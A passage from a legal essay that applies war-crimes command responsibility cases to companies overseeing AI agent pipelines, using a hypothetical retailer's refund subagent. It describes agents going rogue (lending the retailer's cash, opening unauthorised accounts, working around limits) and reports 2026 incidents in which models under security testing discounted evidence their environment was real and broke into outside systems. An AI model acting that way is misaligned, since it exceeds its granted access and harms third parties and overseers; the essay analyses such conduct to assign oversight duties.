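Permissions, spending limits and the power to halt a run deserve the most weight, because they let a company prevent harm directly. Being able to see the subagent's activity is weaker evidence of control, though it matters a great deal in establishing what the company knew. A retailer that can read the logs but can only email the payments firm about them has little more control than Halilović, whose team could report and recommend.

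Writing instructions counts toward effective control only if the subagent follows them. Suppose the payment subagent acts on the orchestrator's instruction only after the payments firm's own fraud check approves it. The orchestration provider then resembles Halilović again, because its instruction needs someone else's confirmation. But if the fraud check approves everything, the confirmation is a formality and the orchestration provider has more control than the design suggests.

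The power to send a task to a different subagent is partly like the power to move units. The remaining signs don't carry over well. Software has no ideology, and customers can learn from a retailer's public profile whom to complain to, but not who can stop a payment. The capacity to negotiate on behalf of a force is also a poor guide, since an orchestration provider may sign the contracts with suppliers but be unable to change their agents. The closest equivalent to an official position is a contract naming the company in charge, since the software itself has none, and the Hadžihasanović ruling suggests treating that contract as a starting point for the evidence.

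The signs that control is missing are easier to apply to AI agents. A payments firm may be the only company able to change or stop its subagent, a subagent may regularly fail to follow instructions, or instructions may get lost as they pass from one agent to the next. In each case, the company earlier in the chain probably has less control than its pipeline diagram suggests.

### Agents that are too fast to review or out of reach

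An agent can act faster than any person can check. Suppose a fault makes the payment subagent send 1,000 wrong refunds a minute, and a manager at the retailer needs five minutes to notice and stop it. By then, 5,000 refunds have gone out. If the retailer had set a limit of 200 refunds an hour, at most 200 would have gone out in that time.

The retailer could have had control even though it could not review each refund. Customary law "does not define precisely the means by which the control must be exercised", according to the passage reproduced in IRMCT's *Effective control v. substantial influence*. Mucić had control over his guards without watching every one of them. The retailer's control depends on which limits it could have set before the run and how soon it could have stopped the run once it had started. If the payments firm offers only a stop button and no limits, the retailer has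 no realistic way to prevent the first 5,000 refunds, but it does have control over later ones.

Lack of access to the agent is a more serious obstacle, as it was for Stuxnet's operators. A commercial agent might run on a customer's offline device, or on another company's servers that its operator can't access. A human patrol that loses radio contact may still be under effective control, because the commander can punish its members when they return. An operator can't punish software, so an operator that also can't reach the agent may have no control over it when the harm occurs.

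However, some controls work without contact with the agent. A retailer can give an agent permissions that expire after ten minutes, or a payment account that holds only £500. An operator that set such limits has kept some control over how much harm the agent can do, though it cannot correct or recall the agent. It is uncertain how much of this a court would accept as effective control, because the war crimes cases dealt with people, who could disobey a limit but also receive a new order.

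### Agents that reinterpret an instruction or leave their task

Suppose the retailer allows refunds for damaged goods, and the subagent that checks claims starts counting a dented box as damage. Under Buchan and Tsagourias's distinction, that subagent is still a subordinate. If the payment subagent started lending out the retailer's spare cash to earn interest, it would have gone rogue and would no longer be a subordinate.

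The distinction has some support in the Hadžihasanović ruling, where the detachment's independence was a large part of the case against control. But as a general rule it would defeat much of the doctrine's purpose, because superiors must also prevent acts they never asked for. Nobody prosecuted Mucić for ordering the murders and torture at Čelebići. His guards went far beyond any legitimate task and, by his own lawyers' account, tried to hide their offences from him, but they remained his subordinates.

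The line is also hard to draw. If a refund fails several times, the payment subagent might open an account in the customer's name with another payment service to deliver the money. It would still be pursuing the goal it received, but by a means nobody authorised. A broad instruction makes the line even harder to draw, because an agent told to "keep customers happy" can fit almost any generous act into its task.

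Whether someone could stop an agent matters more than why it strayed. If the retailer can cut off the payment subagent's access within a minute, it has control over the unauthorised lending as well as over an ordinary mistake. If nobody can access the agent that checks claims, even a harmless-looking reinterpretation of "damaged" may be beyond anyone's control. Buchan and Tsagourias are right that an agent with a different goal may be harder to stop, particularly if it works around its limits. Going rogue is therefore evidence that control has failed. A court would have to weigh it with the other evidence, as the judges did with the abductions, and should not treat it as automatically ending the relationship.

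### Giving up control

Command responsibility punishes superiors for failing to use their power, so leaving its power over a subagent unused does not help a company escape liability. A contract that assigns all control to the payments firm does not help the retailer much either if the retailer's staff can still withdraw the subagent's permissions, because judges look at actual power.

A company that really has given up control is in a stronger position. The ICTY appeal judges have held that superiors must have had their powers "prior to" failing to use them. Hadžihasanović's corps chose to use the El Mujahedin detachment, but that choice did not prove control over it. The judges left open that benefiting from such a unit could bring "some form of responsibility" if prosecutors charged it properly, but did not say which form. Under the existing cases, a retailer that connected a subagent it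 could never direct or stop would probably not be the subagent's superior.

Tying liability to effective control gives companies a reason to avoid having that control. A retailer that pays for logs, spending limits and a stop button acquires the powers of a superior, while a competitor that buys a cheaper service it cannot inspect or control does not. The competitor's customers are in more danger, yet they have a weaker claim against it if they are harmed.

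One remedy would be to apply the duty at the point when the company decides to release or connect the agent. Until then, the retailer can still decide which permissions to grant, insist on a stop function or refuse the service. Similarly, a commander can control a weapon that nobody can recall only before launching it. The text of the Rome Statute partly supports this approach, because it makes superiors responsible for crimes that result from a failure "to exercise control properly", and a careless release could be such a failure.

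But the Statute also requires the superior to have effective control over the forces, and it covers a military commander only if the commander knew, or should have known, that the forces "were committing or about to commit" crimes. At the moment of release, there may be no foreseeable wrong. A duty that covered every loss of control would also discourage sensible delegation. For example, a small shop that hands its payments to a specialist gives up control over them, but its customers' money is probably safer as a result.

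A narrower duty would be easier to justify. It would apply if a company gave up a safeguard that it could have kept at reasonable cost, and had notice of the kind of harm the safeguard would have prevented. For example, the retailer might remove its limit on unreviewed refunds a week after the payments firm warned of duplicate payments. This new rule would depart too far from the existing cases for a criminal court. In a civil court it would closely resemble ordinary negligence, where judges can already ask whether a company took reasonable care in choosing and setting up its software. The control cases would mainly help judges identify which powers a careful company should have kept.

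## What a superior knew or should have known

Command responsibility requires that a superior knew of the wrong or had enough warning of it, so a company is not automatically at fault for failing to stop a subagent it had the power to stop. Courts and treaties have used at least five tests for this knowledge or warning, and a manager could be liable under one and blameless under another. The tests range from the case of General Yamashita, which on its harshest reading is the strictest on superiors, to the most lenient, from the court-martial of Captain Medina, whose infantry company carried out the My Lai massacre.

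### The Yamashita case

Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of the Japanese army in the Philippines on 9 October 1944, shortly before American troops landed there. By the time he surrendered on 3 September 1945, Japanese forces had murdered, raped and tortured civilians and prisoners on an enormous scale. American prosecutors charged Yamashita with failing to control his troops. They did not accuse him of ordering the crimes, and the charge did not state that he knew of them. He answered that he had known nothing of the crimes because American attacks had cut his communications and scattered his forces.

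A military commission of five American generals sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death in December 1945. The commission called it "absurd" to consider a commander a murderer because one of his soldiers commits a murder. But it held that a commander could be criminally liable for widespread crimes if there was "no effective attempt by a commander to discover and control the criminal acts". The ICTY appeal judges later examined this reasoning in the Čelebići case.

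In February 1946 the US Supreme Court voted six to two not to intervene in Yamashita's case. Chief Justice Stone wrote for the majority that the law of war obliges commanders to take the measures that are within their power and appropriate in the circumstances to control their troops. The majority considered only whether the commission had lawful authority to try Yamashita, so it did not review the evidence or decide whether he knew of his troops' crimes.

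Justice Murphy dissented because nobody had charged Yamashita with taking part in the crimes or knowing of them. Murphy wrote that American forces had done all they could to wreck Yamashita's command and were now condemning him for the resulting disorder. Justice Rutledge objected mainly that the trial was unfair, because the commission accepted hearsay and gave the defence too little time to prepare. He also complained that the findings didn't make clear whether Yamashita had knowingly let his troops commit crimes or had negligently failed to discover them. The army hanged Yamashita later that month.

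Lawyers still disagree about what rule the case established. If Murphy described it correctly, the rule comes close to strict liability. Smidt (2000), in *Yamashita, Medina, and Beyond*, a study of American military law, reads it as a "knew or should have known" test and thinks the circumstantial evidence of actual knowledge was overwhelming. The ICTY judges took a middle view, that such widespread and prolonged crimes must have put Yamashita on notice. Because the findings were ambiguous and there was no review of the evidence, the case is poor authority for any precise test. On the harshest reading, a retailer would be liable for its payment subagent's errors even if someone else's attack had disabled all the retailer's monitoring.

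### "Should have known"

The Rome Statute's test for military commanders requires some fault. In the International Criminal Court's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009), three judges deciding whether the evidence justified trying Bemba wrote that "should have known" is "a form of negligence". A commander must take steps to learn what the troops are doing and inquire even when no information about a crime is available at the time.

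A commander who exercised due diligence and still did not learn of the crimes is not liable. The judges took that limit from the trial judgment in Blaškić, a Yugoslav tribunal case, although the tribunal's appeal judges had already rejected the Blaškić test as a reading of their own Statute.

By analogy, a retailer that kept no record of its payment subagent's activity could not use that as a defense. A court would ask what a careful retailer would have found out.

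The same judges also listed facts that can help to prove actual knowledge, such as the number of crimes, how long they went on, where the commander was and whether the commander belonged to an organisation with "established reporting and monitoring systems". On its own, that last factor would give companies an incentive to avoid monitoring, since it makes knowledge easier to prove. The "should have known" standard largely removes that incentive because it also covers companies that never looked.

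This reading remains largely untested. At the appeal hearing, a speaker pointed out that the trial judges had convicted Bemba on actual knowledge and found it "unnecessary" to use the lower standard (International Criminal Court transcript, 2018). Some scholars also think negligence is too low a bar for such serious crimes.

### "Had reason to know"

The Yugoslav tribunal (ICTY) requires that some information was actually available to the superior. In the Čelebići appeal, prosecutors wanted the test to cover superiors who had no information because they had seriously neglected their duty to obtain it. The judges refused. They wrote that a commander who fails to set up a monitoring system may face military discipline, but that this failure "will not necessarily result in criminal liability".

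The information may be written or oral, and it does not have to describe a particular crime. The judges gave the example of a commander who hears that some soldiers are violent or unstable, or were drinking before a mission. The superior need not have read the information, as long as it was provided or available. A superior who has the means to find out but deliberately avoids doing so can't rely on ignorance either.

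Two of the post-war cases the ICTY judges reviewed involved business managers. Mummenthey, an SS officer who ran enterprises using concentration camp prisoners, claimed not to know about conditions there. His judges replied that "it was his duty to know", but they had also found that he did know. In the Roechling steelworks case, the court held that Roechling had a duty to keep himself informed about deported workers, and added that he could not have missed the prisoners' uniforms during his inspections. The ICTY judges concluded that every court that spoke of a duty to know also had evidence of notice.

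Extracts from IRMCT's *Had reason to know standard* show that the Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges followed Čelebići after the trial judges had named criminal negligence as a "third basis of liability".

Notice also depends on the kind of crime. Rasim Delić, the Bosnian army commander whom Halilović served under, was later tried for crimes by the El Mujahedin detachment. According to the International Crimes Database's *Prosecutor v. Rasim Delić*, the trial judges found that he had reason to know that its members would treat captives cruelly at Livade, but not that they would murder them. The judges also found that he had no information alarming enough to put him on notice of a separate set of crimes at Kesten. He received three years in prison. On this approach, a warning that a subagent sometimes sends refunds late would not put a superior on notice that it might disclose customers' bank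 details.

When a superior has some general information, the two tests are close. ICTY judges saw "no material difference" between a duty to follow up such information and the "should have known" standard applied in some post-war cases. The tests differ most when the superior has no information. A retailer that stores logs nobody reads may have had reason to know, while a competitor that never thought to keep logs may escape liability. This is an odd result for commercial software, where recording what an agent does is usually inexpensive.

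### The test for civilian managers

For civilian superiors, article 28(b) of the Rome Statute replaces "should have known" with conscious disregard of information that "clearly indicated" the crimes. If prosecutors cannot prove actual knowledge, they must show that the information existed, that its meaning was clear and that the superior chose to ignore it. A manager who carelessly overlooked a warning would not meet this test.

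Company managers are civilians, so holding them liable for what they "should have known" about their AI agents would be a deliberate departure from the Rome Statute. Customary law, as the ICRC summarises it, offers some support for a stricter rule, but the Čelebići appeal judges thought it unclear whether civilian and military superiors face the same requirements.

Legislatures have a good argument for choosing a stricter test than article 28(b), at least for companies that can record every action their AI agents take. According to the International Criminal Court, the drafters took a more stringent approach to commanders because of the nature of their responsibility. A civilian manager usually has less control over employees than an officer has over soldiers, and sees less of what they do. The reverse may be true of a company running AI agents, because it can keep a complete record of their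 actions and an officer cannot do that with soldiers. A criminal court, however, could not read the stricter test into the Statute on this basis.

### Actual knowledge in the Medina court-martial

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed at least 150 and perhaps more than 400 unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Smidt recounts that Captain Ernest Medina set up his headquarters about 150 metres from the village. Medina entered the village at about eleven o'clock and came within 100 yards of a ditch full of bodies, though he said he never saw it. He then reported about 90 enemy dead. Army investigators concluded that only about three of them could have been enemy fighters.

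The prosecutors argued that Medina knew exactly what was happening and could have stopped it with a radio call. According to the trial judge Howard's summary of the evidence, they said he was in and around the village from shortly after 7.30 that morning.

Howard told the military jury that a conviction required "actual knowledge plus a wrongful failure to act". Medina had to know that his men were committing the killings or were about to, but he did not have to have seen them. The US Army's manual on the law of war had used a looser test since 1956, covering commanders who should have known through reports or other means. Howard did not apply it because the army had charged Medina under the American military code. Under that code, a person who fails to prevent a crime becomes a party to it only if the inaction was meant to encourage the offenders and did encourage them. The jury acquitted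 Medina of all charges.

Roger Clark, a law professor, thought the instruction too narrow. Howard had reduced the main charge from murder to manslaughter, which requires only culpable negligence under the military code. ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* quotes Clark's broader objection that requiring actual knowledge is "an invitation to the commander to see and hear no evil".

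Smidt doubts that a looser instruction would have changed the verdict. A commander should know about crimes when reports of them build up over months, as they could have in the Philippines, but the killings at My Lai took a few hours. The argument is persuasive about reports, but less so about an officer 150 metres from the shooting, who had reason to ask what his men were firing at.

Smidt's point about time matters a great deal for AI agents. In the example of the 5,000 wrong refunds, reports had only five minutes to build up. A court that looked only at what the manager learned in those five minutes would usually find no knowledge, so it would have to ask what the manager knew about the risk before the run began.

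### The same evidence under each test

Suppose the payment subagent has been sending some refunds to the wrong cards for three weeks. The retailer's operations manager could have stopped it but did nothing. A customer's lawyers find five pieces of evidence:

- The retailer's server holds logs that list the wrong cards, but nobody has opened them.
- An automatic alert told the manager that 40 refunds had gone to cards that did not match the orders. The manager read it and did nothing.
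- The developer had published test results showing that its model sometimes changed account numbers during long tasks.
- A customer had complained to the manager that a refund never arrived.
- The payments firm sends the retailer two million lines of activity data a day, and a few hundred of them show the fault.

The table gives the likely result, by analogy, for each piece of evidence on its own. It leaves out the harshest reading of Yamashita, under which the manager would be liable whatever the evidence.

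| Evidence | Should have known | Had reason to know | Consciously disregarded | Actual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unread logs | Yes | Probably, because they were available | No, unless the manager avoided them on purpose | No |
| Ignored alert | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its meaning was clear | Yes, if the manager understood and believed it |
| Published test results | Yes, if a careful retailer would have checked them | Possibly, if the retailer had received them | Probably not, because they show only a risk | No |
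| Customer complaint | Yes, if a proper inquiry would have found the fault | Possibly, if it was unusual enough to justify an inquiry | Probably not | No |
| Data stream too large to review | Yes, if affordable software could have searched it | Doubtful | No | No |

The published test results resemble the report that some soldiers are unstable. They describe a tendency rather than a particular wrong, which can be enough under Čelebići. But publication alone may not make them available in the required sense, because developers publish a great deal and the retailer may not know which model its supplier uses. The retailer would be in a much worse position if the payments firm had sent it the results with a note about account numbers.

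One complaint about a missing refund is routine for a large retailer, but ten similar complaints in a week would warrant an inquiry and make it much harder for the manager to claim that nothing seemed wrong.

The data stream is the hardest case. The retailer technically possessed the information, and the ICTY judges did not require a superior to have read it. But they also wanted courts to consider the superior's specific situation, and nobody can read two million lines a day. If the retailer's real failure was that it did not install software to search the data, that looks like the failure to set up monitoring for which Čelebići ruled out criminal liability. The "should have known" standard works better here because a court can ask what a search would have cost and whether it would have found the fault. Otherwise, a supplier could send its customers everything and later argue that it had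 warned them.

### Whether technical ignorance excuses

Many managers responsible for an AI pipeline could not explain how its model works. That should rarely matter under the knowledge tests, which concern what subordinates are doing. For example, a manager can know that agents are sending refunds to the wrong cards without knowing why.

The case is harder if the manager receives a warning but can't understand it, for example because the alert contains only an error code and a list of transaction numbers. Failing to understand the alert would be a weak excuse under the "should have known" standard. The Blaškić passage that the International Criminal Court adopted takes the commander's position into account, but rules out ignorance as a defence if it results from negligence in the commander's duties. A manager who can't read the alerts should find an engineer to interpret them. The "had reason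 to know" standard leads to much the same result, because an unexplained alert about payments is a reason to ask questions.

Article 28(b) is more lenient. A court would have to decide to whom the information must have "clearly indicated" the wrong. If it need only consider what was clear to the individual manager, a company could protect its managers by choosing people who do not understand the software. A civil version of the test should therefore depend on what would be clear to a competent person in that job who had taken the advice such a person would normally seek.

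Sometimes even an expert could not have predicted the fault, as may be true of the blocked card. None of these tests would then make the manager liable for the first harm, except under the harshest reading of Yamashita.

### Earlier wrongs as a warning

By the time of a second harm, the superior has had a warning. Milorad Krnojelac, who ran a prison camp in Bosnia, saw one of his guards beat a detainee after a failed escape. The Yugoslav tribunal's appeal judges held that this did not prove he knew guards were torturing others, but that it could be alarming enough to alert him to the risk. He also knew that guards were mistreating detainees and interrogating them frequently, and the judges convicted him of failing to prevent later torture.

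In the Hadžihasanović case, the trial judges appeared to go further, writing that a superior who fails to punish known crimes thereby has reason to know of a real and reasonable risk that they will happen again. The appeal judgment, ICTY (2008), warned that treating this as automatic would be an error of law. A court has to ask in each case whether the earlier crimes were alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Failure to punish is relevant, partly because subordinates are likely to take it as acceptance or even encouragement.

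If nobody changes a faulty subagent, it will probably make the same mistake when the same conditions return, though not because going unpunished encouraged it. In this respect, an earlier error is better evidence about software than about a soldier. The evidence weakens when the software or its task changes, so an error by last year's version on a different kind of payment might be poor evidence about the current version.

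### The security-testing incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September, and described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

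Cases involving Meta and Google also became public in the same period. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and *The Indian Express* reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

These are the dates of disclosure, and notice can begin much earlier. Anthropic's notice would begin when its staff discovered the first incident, or when they had information that should have made them look for one. If all four incidents had already occurred by then, the first could not have served as a warning about the other three. If staff discovered the first and then ran another test without checking the connection, they would have had reason to know of the risk. The order in which the incidents became public does not show which of these happened.

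For other companies, notice could begin with the first disclosure. A company that started a similar test in October 2026 without checking whether its models could reach real systems would find it hard to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable. But a company that confirmed an incident in September may have run its test before the first disclosure.

The scope of the warning depends on how broadly one reads the incidents. Read narrowly, they are a warning about network settings in security tests. Anthropic's finding that the models discounted evidence about their surroundings is a broader warning. Suppose the retailer tests its refund pipeline and tells the agents that no real money is involved, but leaves the pipeline connected to its real bank account. After September 2026, a careful retailer would have good reason to check that connection. Under the Delić approach, the same incidents would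 be no warning that a subagent might misread the refund policy.

### Foreseeability in negligence law

American negligence law applies a similar test but does not require a superior or a subordinate. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, courts judge whether someone took reasonable care mainly by weighing the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions. Usually, the defendant need only have been able to foresee the general type of harm, not exactly how it came about.

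That helps claimants harmed by AI agents, whose particular errors can be very hard to predict. Selbst, in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), argued that this unpredictability is a serious problem for negligence law, because people who rely on an AI system often cannot anticipate or guard against its mistakes. If the court asks whether the retailer could have foreseen that the payment subagent would swap two digits in a card number, the answer is probably no, but if it asks about payments to the wrong person, the answer is almost certainly yes. Earlier incidents make the broader description easier to defend and precautions more reasonable to expect.

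*Operational Agency* proposes that courts also look at the software. When tracing fault to the people behind an AI system, courts would treat its predictive processing, roughly its capacity to anticipate results, as a stand-in for foresight. This could be useful if the payment subagent calculated that a refund was probably a duplicate and sent it anyway. But a prediction that stays inside the software does not warn the retailer. If the subagent wrote the prediction to a log that the retailer could search, the retailer would be in much the same position as with its other unread logs. A prediction that only the payments firm could see would be a warning available to that firm, not to the retailer.

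## Necessary and reasonable measures

Command responsibility requires a superior to act once they know of a wrong or have enough warning of it. According to Case Matrix Network's case-law digest, the Yugoslav tribunal's judges in the Halilović appeal defined necessary measures as those that are appropriate for preventing or punishing the crime and show that the superior genuinely tried to do so. Reasonable measures are those within the superior's actual power.

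### Preventing, repressing and reporting

Article 28 of the Rome Statute imposes three duties: to prevent crimes, to repress them, and to submit the matter to the competent authorities for investigation and prosecution. The judges who sent Bemba's case to trial matched these duties to the time before, during and after a crime. The trial judges later read "repress" as including punishment, so that duty can also apply after a crime. The Yugoslav tribunal's Statute has only the duties to prevent and to punish, but reporting a crime can be a suitable measure under it if the report is likely to start an investigation.

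Punishing subordinates after a crime does not excuse a superior's failure to prevent it. In the case of Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb leader, the Yugoslav tribunal's trial judges explained that the duties to prevent and to punish concern different conduct at different times. They wrote, in a passage reproduced by Case Matrix Network, that a superior "cannot make up for his failure to act by punishing the subordinates afterwards". Otherwise a superior could let a crime happen and escape liability by disciplining the perpetrators.

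The rule applies only if the superior had the required knowledge in time. Suppose the payments firm tells the retailer's operations manager on Monday that its subagent has started swapping digits in card numbers. The manager does nothing, and on Thursday 300 refunds go to strangers. On Friday the manager stops the subagent and repays every customer. By analogy, the manager still failed to prevent the harm, even though the repayment reduces the customers' losses. If the first warning had come on Thursday evening, stopping the subagent and repaying the customers might have been all that anyone could expect.

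A superior who does nothing has the weakest defence. Ferdinand Nahimana had the power to stop criminal broadcasts by the Rwandan radio station RTLM but took no measures. The Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges held that the trial court therefore did not need to specify what he could have done. If a superior did act, the prosecution has to show why the action was not enough. In another case at the tribunal, the prefect Bagambiki had suspended a local mayor over the mayor's role in a massacre. The judges found that the prosecutors had not proved a failure to punish, because they offered no evidence of any other punishment available to a prefect.

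### Bemba's troops in the Central African Republic

Bemba had also taken some measures. He was president of the Movement for the Liberation of Congo (MLC), a political party based in the north-west of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and commander-in-chief of its armed wing. In October 2002 he sent troops into the Central African Republic to help its president, Ange-Félix Patassé, suppress a rebellion led by General François Bozizé. MLC soldiers murdered, raped and robbed civilians there before withdrawing in March 2003.

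In the first days of the operation, Bemba set up an inquiry under Colonel Mondonga, which led to the court-martial of seven soldiers for pillaging. In November he visited the country, met Patassé and the United Nations representative, and gave a speech to his troops. In late December a commission questioned witnesses about pillaging in the Congolese town of Zongo. In early 2003 Bemba wrote to the UN representative and to the International Federation for Human Rights, which had published a report on the crimes, and the MLC sent a mission to the town of Sibut.

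In March 2016 the trial judges convicted him, as a person effectively acting as a military commander, of murder, rape and pillaging. It was the International Criminal Court's first conviction for command responsibility, and the judges later sentenced him to 18 years in prison. They found that his measures were all limited in their mandate, execution or results. The Mondonga inquiry had not questioned suspects about murder or pursued reports of rape, and the soldiers on trial had taken only minor items and small sums of money. The judges also concluded that Bemba had acted mainly to protect the MLC's image. They named six further measures he could have taken:

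1. Train the troops properly in the law of war and supervise them adequately.
2. Start genuine and full investigations, and try and punish the offenders.
3. Give the commanders in the field further, clear orders to prevent crimes.
4. Change where the troops were deployed, for example to reduce their contact with civilians.
5. Remove, replace or dismiss soldiers and officers who had committed or condoned crimes.
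6. Share information with the Central African authorities or others, and support their investigations.

The judges described withdrawal as another key measure. Bemba first considered it in November 2002 but did not withdraw the troops until March 2003, and did so for political reasons.

### The acquittal

In the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018), three of the five appeal judges acquitted Bemba. They first excluded 18 of the criminal acts behind his conviction, because these had entered the case only after the pre-trial judges confirmed the charges. That left one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillaging. For these crimes, the majority held that the trial judges were unreasonable to find that Bemba had not taken all necessary and reasonable measures.

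The majority devoted much of its reasoning to the danger of hindsight. After a crime, a court can always think of something else the commander might have done, but that does not prove that the commander acted unreasonably at the time. Judges must identify a specific, available measure that a reasonably diligent commander in a comparable position would have taken. They must also consider which crimes the commander knew or should have known about, and when.

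A commander also does not have to use "every single conceivable measure within his or her arsenal". The majority allowed commanders to weigh benefits and drawbacks and to choose the measure that disrupts a military operation least, provided they can reasonably expect it to prevent or repress the crimes. This is more lenient in tone than a 2011 judgment of the Rwanda tribunal, in which the trial judges told General Augustin Bizimungu that protecting civilian lives can't simply come second to military considerations. The two judgments are closer than they sound, because a less disruptive measure that probably won't work would fail the majority's test too.

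The majority found that the trial judges had paid too little attention to Bemba's remoteness from his troops, who were in a foreign country. He argued that his investigators depended on the local authorities for access, movement and contact with civilians. The trial judges had also not addressed his claim that he wrote to that country's prime minister to request an international inquiry.

The majority held that a commander must act in good faith, but that wanting to protect the troops' reputation does not make a measure less necessary or reasonable. They thought the trial judges' view of Bemba's motives had influenced their whole assessment. They also objected that the prosecutors had never notified him of the allegation that he should have moved his troops away from civilians. Bemba said he would have answered that moving them was unfeasible or would have exposed soldiers to friendly fire.

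The trial judges had blamed Bemba for the weaknesses of his inquiries. In the majority's view, a commander who sets up an independent inquiry must leave it free to do its work, and its failings are not automatically the commander's. A court must establish that the shortcomings were serious and correctable, and that the commander knew of them and had the authority to correct them. Finally, the trial judges had not estimated how many crimes the troops committed, which matters because measures that were inadequate against 500 crimes might have been adequate against 20.

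### The dissent and later criticism

The two remaining judges would have upheld the conviction (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sanji Mmasenono Monageng and Judge Piotr Hofmański*). They accepted that a commander's duty depends on the commander's actual powers, and disagreed with the majority mainly about its treatment of the evidence.

The dissenters doubted the distinction between what Bemba could have done and what he should have done, since either way a court has to imagine measures he did not take. They thought the six measures were not abstract, because they followed from the trial judges' detailed findings on his powers. As for remoteness, two of Bemba's own missions had worked inside the Central African Republic during the operation. One witness had said that inquiries normally included members from both countries, because the local members could help with addresses, language and contacts.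 The majority treated this testimony as evidence of the difficulties, while the dissenters thought it showed how to overcome them. The witness who mentioned the letter to the prime minister had never seen it, and no copy was in evidence.

Monageng and Hofmański thought it irrelevant who had caused the inquiries' shortcomings. In their view, a commander who does not follow up an unsatisfactory inquiry with other available measures has not fulfilled the duty. They found no sign that the trial judges had treated motive as decisive. They also thought the charges gave Bemba enough notice about troop movements, because they described his control over deployment and alleged that he had delayed withdrawal. The trial evidence recorded between 500 and 815 reported victims of rape and murder, and the true number was probably much higher.

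The dissenters complained above all that the majority left the important facts undecided. The majority did not determine how many crimes there had been, whether Bemba had sent the letter or what he should have done. This was partly because the judges disagreed about when an appeal court should overturn a trial court's findings. The majority held that it must overturn findings that "can reasonably be called into doubt", whereas the dissenters asked whether a reasonable trial court could have reached them. The acquittal therefore does not establish that Bemba did enough.

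The majority's reasoning is weakest on rape, which made up most of the crimes left in the case. The trial judges had found that the Mondonga inquiry did not pursue reports of rape and that the Zongo commission dealt only with pillaging. An inquiry into pillaging is not a measure against rape, even if a court can attribute only a few rapes to the troops.

Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* accepts that distance can affect a commander's knowledge, control and available measures, but rejects a separate standard for remote commanders. It criticises the majority for never setting out fully what Bemba was unable to do. It also quotes Judge Eboe-Osuji, a member of the majority, who wrote separately that remoteness is "only a factor to be considered among other circumstances". Sadat's *Prosecutor v. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2019) says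 that the judges' four opinions had caused considerable confusion about the state of the court's law. The judges also disagreed about causation.

### Steps before, during and after a run

The three duties translate fairly well, by analogy, into steps for an AI pipeline. The table lists each step and the companies that could take it in the refund example.

| When | Step | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
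| Before the run | Test the combined pipeline | The orchestration provider, with the payments firm's cooperation and realistic cases from the retailer |
| Before the run | Narrow the agents' permissions | The retailer, for its refund account and spending limits; the payments firm, for its subagent's connection to the banks |
| Before the run | Require human approval for irreversible acts | The retailer chooses which refunds wait for a clerk; the orchestration provider builds the pause into the software |
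| During the run | Halt it | The retailer, for the whole pipeline; the payments firm, for its subagent |
| During the run | Revoke access | The retailer, for its refund account; the payments firm, for the bank connection |
| After the run | Repair the fault | The payments firm, the orchestration provider or the developer, depending on whether the fault is in the subagent, the orchestrator or the model |
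| After the run | Notify suppliers, regulators and victims | Whichever company finds the fault tells the others; the retailer tells its customers; each company reports to its own regulators |

Tests of single agents would have missed the blocked card, because each agent worked as specified. A test of the combined pipeline with a deliberately slow bank could have exposed the problem. No company can easily run that test alone, so the retailer would probably need a contract that requires the payments firm to cooperate.

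Human approval is most useful for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment to a card the customer has never used before or deleting an order record. It does little good if the person approving has no time to think. A clerk who must approve 800 refunds in an eight-hour day has 36 seconds for each.

The Bemba majority allowed commanders to choose the least disruptive measure, which is a sensible approach to halting agents. If the fault affects only refunds to new cards, the retailer can suspend those and let the rest continue. If nobody knows the cause, a partial stop might miss the fault, and halting the whole pipeline may be the only step the retailer can reasonably expect to work.

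Repairing a fault after one harm helps prevent the next, so a company that leaves a known fault in place fails to prevent the later harms it causes. Repairing it without telling anyone is not enough either. The Rome Statute requires a report only to authorities that can investigate and prosecute, but in a pipeline there are good reasons to tell others too. The payments firm's other customers may be exposed to the same fault, and people whose bank details have gone to a stranger can't protect themselves until they know.

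Reporting is also a poor substitute for direct action by the superior. According to Case Matrix Network's digest, Bemba's letter asking the United Nations for an investigation did not satisfy the pre-trial judges. He sent it more than two months after the intervention began, although he could have started an internal investigation. Similarly, a retailer that can cut off the payment subagent's access should do that before emailing the payments firm.

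The developer can take the fewest useful steps. It can correct the model, warn its customers and suspend an account, but it does not know the retailer's refund policy and cannot decide which payments need a clerk.

### A defence of reasonable effort

In a civil court that followed the Bemba majority, the customer would have to name a specific step that the retailer failed to take, such as keeping a refund limit in force after a warning. A general complaint that the retailer should have monitored its agents better would not be enough. The customer would also have to show that the step was available at the time, explain why a careful retailer would have taken it given what the staff knew, and raise the omission early enough for the retailer to answer it.

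The retailer's best defence would be a dated record of what its staff knew, which measures they considered, why they expected the chosen ones to work, and what they did when a measure failed. The retailer's motive would not matter, even if it acted mainly to avoid bad publicity. Distance from the supplier's servers would help only if it made a particular step harder, so it would not excuse leaving in place a permission that the retailer's own staff could withdraw remotely.

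The majority and the dissent could reach different results when a retailer relies on a flawed outside audit. Suppose the retailer hires a firm to test the pipeline, and the testers try only refunds in pounds, although a third of customers pay in euros. Under the majority's approach, the retailer is at fault only if the gap was serious, the retailer knew of it, and the retailer could have had it corrected. The dissenters would ask whether the retailer had done everything necessary and reasonable, whoever was to blame for the gap. Their approach suits commercial software better, because a retailer can read the scope of an audit in a few minutes and order another test, while Bemba's investigators were working in a war.

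A civil claimant would also face a lower standard of proof than Bemba's prosecutors, who had to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. The majority's demand for a specific, available measure would still be useful in a civil court, because it would prevent a claimant from winning just by listing every safeguard on the market.

### Whether a supervising agent is enough

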